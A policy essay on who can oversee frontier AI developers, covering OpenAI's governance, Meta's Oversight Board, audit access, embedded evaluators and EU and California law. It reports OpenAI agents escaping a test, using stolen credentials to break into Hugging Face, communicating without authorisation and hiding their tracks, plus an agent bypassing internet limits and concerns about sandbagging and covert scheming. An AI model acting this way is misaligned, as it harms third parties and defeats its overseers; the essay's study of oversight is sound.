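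### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in control, with a duty to pursue OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to enrich investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

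Investors had no legal way to reverse Altman's dismissal, but OpenAI could not function without its staff and depended heavily on Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had a deal to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The episode is limited evidence about safety oversight, because the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. The directors had also given employees little explanation, and so little reason to support them. Still, the directors had full formal power to make the decision, and people with no such power over them reversed it in less than a week.

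In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. The plan was subject to oversight that OpenAI had not created. State attorneys general supervise the assets of charities, and OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. Former employees and charities urged both offices to intervene. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control.

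OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI had accepted several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
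- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The chair of that committee may observe the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the committee, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

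The limit on shared directors addressed an obvious weakness. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the company the Foundation was supposed to control. Two independent directors are an improvement, but the other directors can easily outvote them.

The conditions have more effect on who can end the arrangement. OpenAI tried to remove the nonprofit's control when that control became inconvenient, and it would now have to get any similar plan past two elected attorneys general. Anthropic has made no comparable promise to a public authority about its trust. But OpenAI made its promises to the attorneys general, and a person harmed by its models could not use those promises to demand a hearing. Nor does that person have a right to ask the safety committee to halt a release, or to receive an answer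 from it.

### An appeals board for social media

Meta's Oversight Board takes complaints from outside the company, though they concern social media posts rather than the release of AI models. Since October 2020, users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process have been able to ask the board to overturn a decision about a post on Facebook or Instagram.

Meta pays for the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take that money back, but it decides whether to give more. The company picked the first co-chairs, who helped it choose other members. Neither Meta nor the trustees may remove a member because of a ruling, which makes the board much more independent than an ordinary internal committee.

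The Oversight Board's decision about a particular post binds Meta unless complying would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In 2023 the board considered a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. It overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

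By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board. The board had published 20 decisions and overturned Meta in 14 of them. A user's chance of a hearing was tiny, although one ruling can help others if Meta applies it to similar posts. By the board's count, Meta has acted on most of its recommendations. In January 2025, however, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to reverse them.

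In July 2026 members of the board argued for copying it in AI. Much of it would be worth copying, including the published reasons, the deadline for a reply and the members' protection from dismissal. A similar board could settle disputes about suspended accounts or about what a chatbot should have refused to say.

A copy of Meta's Oversight Board would be less useful for the decisions that put the most people at risk. The board has binding power over whether individual posts are restored or removed, which has almost no effect on Meta's business. Releasing a frontier model is more like Meta's policy change of January 2025, because it is a single decision that has large commercial consequences and affects people everywhere. A faithful copy of the board could overrule an AI developer about one chatbot reply but only advise it about a release. The copy would also have to accept complaints from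 people who are not users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim's complaint had nothing to do with an account or a chatbot's answer.

### Public consultation

Developers have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written itself.

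Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the first showed less bias across nine social categories. This was useful evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

However, the company controlled the steps between the votes and the finished model. Its researchers and their partners decided which people to recruit, removed some statements, merged others and turned the rest into principles suitable for training. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its commercial products, but it did use one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3.

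In 2023, OpenAI awarded ten grants of $100,000 each to teams developing democratic methods of deciding how AI should behave. When it invited applications, it was honest that the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The programme was therefore a form of consultation. Both companies learned from the public but kept the final decision and gave participants no way to appeal against it.

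### The White House Accord

The safety accord that Trump signed with technology executives on 29 September 2026 covers the five main American frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

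Part of this may require little change from some signatories. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reports that its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump official. OpenAI has the committee that the attorneys general insisted on. The outside auditor could add more if it can see the evidence and publish unwelcome findings.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would face no penalty under the accord, and people harmed by the company would gain no right to complain. A signatory that falsely told customers it was complying might break the law against deceptive business practices, but the offence would be the false statement, and a company could avoid it by openly abandoning the promise.

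Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). An official with the president's backing can put considerable pressure on a company. But the president can remove him at any time, and Trump had vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. The accord might therefore lapse without any company breaking its word, if the government stopped asking for results.

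### The case for voluntary restraint

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary oversight. Anthropic published its scaling policy more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks by the time California's legislators required them. Without those early versions, the legislators would have had less to build on. Voluntary rules can also be stricter than the law. SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop training a model, whereas Anthropic tried to set one in its original policy.

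The companies also showed restraint in 2026. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

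OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator might have needed months to order these steps. They delayed OpenAI while it was competing with well-funded rivals, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity.

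It is largely true that OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after their agents had entered other people's systems, with journalists and officials watching. The pauses still had value, since a company that stops after an accident is safer than one that carries on. The larger problem is that the company itself decides when a voluntary pause ends. OpenAI said that it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hugging Face had no right to see the evidence for OpenAI's confidence or to object before the work resumed.

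## Who can look inside a frontier developer, and who sets the terms?

The access a developer grants largely determines how thoroughly an outsider such as Hugging Face can check the developer's safeguards. The kinds of access can be roughly ranked by how much they let the outsider see.

### A ladder of access

Public documents, such as safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, provide the lowest level of access. Anyone can check whether they agree with each other and with the company's earlier promises, but readers cannot tell what the company left out. Dario Amodei has conceded of Anthropic's own documents, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

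An outsider who can query the finished model can verify claims about its behaviour, such as that it refuses to help with a weapon. Querying can also uncover serious faults. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, probed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two security holes and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But a finished product is only one version of a model, with filters around it, and querying it reveals little about the models a company uses in-house.

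An outsider with access to internal test results can check whether the company's public summary matches what its researchers found. If they can rerun some of the tests, they can also confirm that the company ran them as described. They may still miss a danger the company never tested for.

Deeper access includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the records of its training. With the weights, researchers can train a copy further to see what a determined attacker could make it do, or look for signs that it deliberately underperforms on tests. The Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, tested GPT-4 before its release. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing some training of its own. Training records can show whether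 the company rewarded behaviour it claims to discourage, and records of computing use can reveal a large unannounced training run.

Staff interviews help verify claims about how a company makes decisions. A release checklist may show that a manager approved a safety test, but an engineer can say whether the manager had time to read the results.

Incident logs help an assessor check a company's claims that a kind of incident has not happened, or that the company fixed the problem when such an incident did happen. The logs include only what somebody noticed, so the assessor also needs the raw transcripts of what the models did.

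These steps don't follow a strict order. A company may grant an interview more readily than it hands over weights, and an assessor who has the weights but nobody to talk to may not know where to look.

### How far to trust an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. In the paper, an audit means that a third party uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The levels differ in how much the auditors must take on trust.

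| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system and some internal documents | Some errors about that system, with heavy reliance on the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, safety documents, computing records and staff across several departments | Whether tests happened as described and whether practice matches policy |
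| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, and any area that worries the auditors | Subtler errors, and some protection against deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance as a whole | That the company is not deceiving them about anything important |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. The two higher levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues think all frontier developers should start with AAL-1 audits and the leading companies should soon move to AAL-2.

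Their survey found that existing practice up to December 2025 fell well short of AAL-2. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments were one-off, focused on models rather than the organisations that built them, and took place under confidential contracts. The highest level reached was AAL-1, and one of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR criticised the case Anthropic had written rather than building its own.

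Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A developer has many models, and the riskiest may be an internal version with wider permissions than the public product. Changing a filter can also make an earlier test result obsolete. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an OpenAI test, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed them.

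Access is of little use if the auditor has reason to go easy on the company. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose collapses showed what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Their conditions for independence include:

- disclosure of all financial relationships between auditor and company;
- standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor;
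- a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction;
- new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

They also want a public body to supervise the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. They would still leave most auditing to private organisations, because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and could gain from more of it. But the conditions would also restrict those organisations, which makes the proposal more credible.

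### The Hugging Face review

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face led to a test of what outsiders could learn in a few days. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers in search of information for their task, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

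OpenAI let in two people from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the inspection was planned for two days on site. After the researchers noticed gaps in the data, it grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

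The three had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

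OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that they had worried a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

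The review was worth doing. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credited it with revealing the scale of the incident. The researchers also got better evidence by complaining about the gaps. But they could not have forced OpenAI to fill those gaps, and their concern about future invitations affected the published report.

### A promise of employee-like access

Amodei (2026) proposed more permanent inspection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, about two weeks after METR's review. Every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately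 committed to the idea, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other developers.

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that companies should start voluntarily because legislation takes time. Sam Altman said evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

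Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that in private, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The companies and evaluators also discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

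Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

A developer does have secrets worth protecting, because details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker and details of a training method could help a competitor. But the same details may also be evidence for a report's findings. If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can remove that evidence and leave the findings unsupported.

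More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

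Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied leaking it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He and Korbak believed OpenAI had really dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators. It did not publish details of the alleged violations. Either account could be true, or partly true, since an employee can sincerely want to help an inspector and still send a document that the company had forbidden them to share.

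The dispute matters for inspection whichever side is right, because an embedded evaluator depends on employees to explain which records exist and which look odd. Cautious employees will say very little if they do not know what they may tell an evaluator. The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but an evaluator also needs ordinary conversations in which employees do not have to decide whether they are whistleblowing.

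### METR's desk at Anthropic

METR set out its own conditions on 14 October, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, quick publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models that is "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

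The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that met much of this. Six METR employees received company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

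The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains, so even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This seems better than barring evaluators from working at two labs. Brundage and colleagues value auditors who see several companies, because such auditors can recognise problems they have already met elsewhere.

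Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This right is valuable because readers can learn that an expert who saw the redacted material objected to its removal, even though they may not learn what it was.

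METR is alone at the top of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity group SecureBio, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Anthropic decides who moves up, which could discourage new evaluators from criticising it harshly before they have gained the freedom to publish without its approval.

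Security professionals disagreed about how much the METR agreement would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that six people cannot audit a frontier lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic could meet this objection by admitting more people. The Hugging Face review suggests Krell is right to worry, though six people with permanent desks can learn far more than three visitors.

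### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to cut ties with METR, and it did not. But the four agreements are narrower than the access Altman had promised:

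- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
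- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for early 2027. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI set detailed limits on what it can publish. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which describes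 these terms, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's.

OpenAI must also approve in advance which employees Apollo can have substantive discussions with. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee with something awkward to tell Apollo may well not want OpenAI involved.

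OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a weaker defence of what this one assesses. Amodei mainly wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies follow their own safety practices, and thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments does this.

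Goodfire's position raises a separate problem, because an assessor that does other business with a lab could lose that business by writing a harsh report. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to debug models is different from judging the company from outside. Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no stake in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI would do well to apply the same test before calling an assessor independent.

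### By invitation or by law

Both programmes admit outsiders by invitation. Two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, have also carried out tests at OpenAI by invitation, under agreements the company describes as voluntary. A government tester may have more prestige than a nonprofit, but under such an agreement it too needs the company's cooperation.

Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect, and the comparison is useful mainly for the differences it shows. Regulators send examiners into a bank under statutory powers, and the bank cannot choose them or dismiss them for asking unwelcome questions. Frontier developers select their own evaluators, and OpenAI often has a say over individual members of the team as well, according to Mother Jones.

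METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so it has no fee to lose. But developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them for its research, and its work would be much harder if developers shut it out. American banks commonly pay for their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so an examiner who criticises a bank does not lose a customer.

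The public may learn more from Anthropic's arrangement with METR than it would from bank-style inspection. METR can publish its findings over Anthropic's objections, whereas American bank examiners' reports are generally confidential. If a law let inspectors in but kept their reports secret, developers would answer to a regulator, but everyone else would have to trust that the regulator was doing its job.

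Access that depends on a company's invitation is least secure when the company wants to end it. Apollo's four months of access and Transluce's six weeks will run out, and OpenAI has no duty to renew them. Anthropic promised ongoing access, but it did so unilaterally. A contract might hold Anthropic to METR's present terms for a while, but wouldn't oblige it to offer equally good terms next time. A developer is most likely to want inspectors gone when they are about to publish something damaging, which is when the public most needs them to stay.

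Amodei accepts much of this argument. In a 2026 essay he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the five as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. If legislators adopted these principles, a developer could no longer end inspections by declining to renew a contract. How much outsiders gained would depend on the details, particularly whether developers could still pick a lenient inspector.

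### What affected people can see

People harmed or put at risk by a model see much less than any of these assessors. They can read company documents, use the public product, and wait for whatever the assessors publish after redaction. Brundage and colleagues would keep this division even in a mature system. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full audit report, while outsiders might get only a summary or a redacted version.

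There are good reasons not to publish everything. For example, publishing instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would make nobody safer. But an injured person usually needs much narrower information, such as what an agent did on their systems, what warnings the company had, and who decided to continue. A company could give them much of this without publishing its source code.

KJZZ reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. An organisation may therefore learn of an intrusion from the company responsible, after that company has decided what counts as an intrusion. A business with good server records can check OpenAI's account against them, but a customer whose data was on those servers has no such records.

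Affected people also have little influence over what the assessors investigate. The agreements are between the developer and the assessor, and cover important questions such as whether a training run encouraged deception. A hospital worried about a particular intrusion cannot add its own question. An embedded evaluator could investigate the hospital's complaint if its agreement allowed, but would have no obligation to do so.

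Hugging Face may eventually be able to look inside a frontier developer. In October, it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face would have access because Anthropic chose it as an expert, and it would gain no right to inspect OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it.

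## What do AI laws let regulators do, and what do they let affected people do?

Hugging Face has no right to inspect OpenAI, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to OpenAI's models. A regulator with that power can still keep what it learns from everyone else. Five questions are therefore useful for each AI law: whom the developer must inform, who may complain, whether the authority must answer, who may sue, and what anyone can order the developer to do.

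### The Commission's powers over models

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems, including different rules on who can complain about each. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and a system is a product built around a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a general-purpose GPT model.

Articles 53 to 55 of the Act set out the main duties of model providers. All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The public can read the summary of training data, but incident reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that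 enforces these rules, and sometimes to national authorities.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out three main powers:

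- **Documents.** Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office may test a model if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access to source code and appoint independent experts.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

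The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the official text. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the European market over its developer's objections. This partly fills the gap that Rosenbacke and colleagues found when they looked for outsiders who could stop a laboratory. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it will usually act after the release. It may also accept commitments from the developer instead, which it can make binding.

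Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The provider can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. These protections are fair, but the people the model endangers have no matching right to be heard before the Commission decides not to act.

### Who may complain in Europe

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator of product safety. Read alone, Article 85 seems to cover a person harmed by a frontier model, but Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

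People can complain about many of the products that developers build on their own models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most such systems. The official text on EUR-Lex allows the Office to use its powers after an Article 85 complaint. A user who believes that ChatGPT manipulates people in a way the Act prohibits can therefore complain to the Office, but can't use this route to complain that OpenAI failed to assess the dangers of the underlying model, although that failure could harm many more people.

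A complaint about a system can lead the AI Office to enter the company's premises, examine and copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. The Office can also order explanations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can enter only premises in the EU, though, and the main American developers have their headquarters elsewhere.

Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models, can complain about models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to submit a complaint. Hugging Face might qualify because it has its own AI products, but a hospital hacked by an AI agent probably would not. The channel covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, so even an eligible company might have trouble complaining about an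 unreleased model that escaped from a test.

Downstream providers also have a commercial reason not to complain. The complainant must give its name, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused company can get access to the file to defend itself. A start-up may hesitate to accuse the supplier of the model its whole business depends on.

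Two other articles help affected people less than they appear to. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel had recently held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A victim could write to the experts, but the article doesn't require them to send an alert or the Commission to act on one.

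Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Someone who is refused a loan could ask the bank what part the system played. The article places this duty on the organisation using the system, not on the developer of the underlying model.

### A duty to answer, but to other regulators

Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints "into account". The AI Office gives complainants a reference number and tells them if their complaint is outside its remit, but the Act does not require it to investigate or to explain why it does not.

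A national regulator gets much better treatment. If it asks the AI Office to examine a system the Office supervises, the Office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to use its powers or giving its reasons for not using them.

The EU could have given complainants something similar. Its data protection law lets a person go to court if the regulator does not handle their complaint or fails to update them within three months. The AI Act has no equivalent, so complainants get at best answerability from the regulator, not from the developer.

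The Act relies on other laws because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170* in its preamble, EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights AI systems harm. This is plausible for a job applicant who can sue for discrimination, but less so for people a model has put at risk without yet injuring them, who may have no grounds to sue.

The Act does create one opening for lawsuits by adding itself to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of consumers. Such an organisation could seek an injunction if a breach harmed consumers' collective interests, but it could not use this procedure on behalf of a hacked hospital, because a hospital is not a consumer.

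### State laws in America

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

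Someone who reports an incident may never find out what the developer said about it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. There are good security reasons to keep some details secret, but they do not justify preventing victims from reading the reports on their own cases.

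Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The last change would help OpenAI if the attorney general challenged its description of GPT-5.3-Codex, since the company could argue that it had read an ambiguous rule in good faith.

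The narrower definition of an incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A model that escapes human control clearly counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in this attack. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category might apply, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI decides first whether it does, and Hugging Face cannot appeal against that decision.

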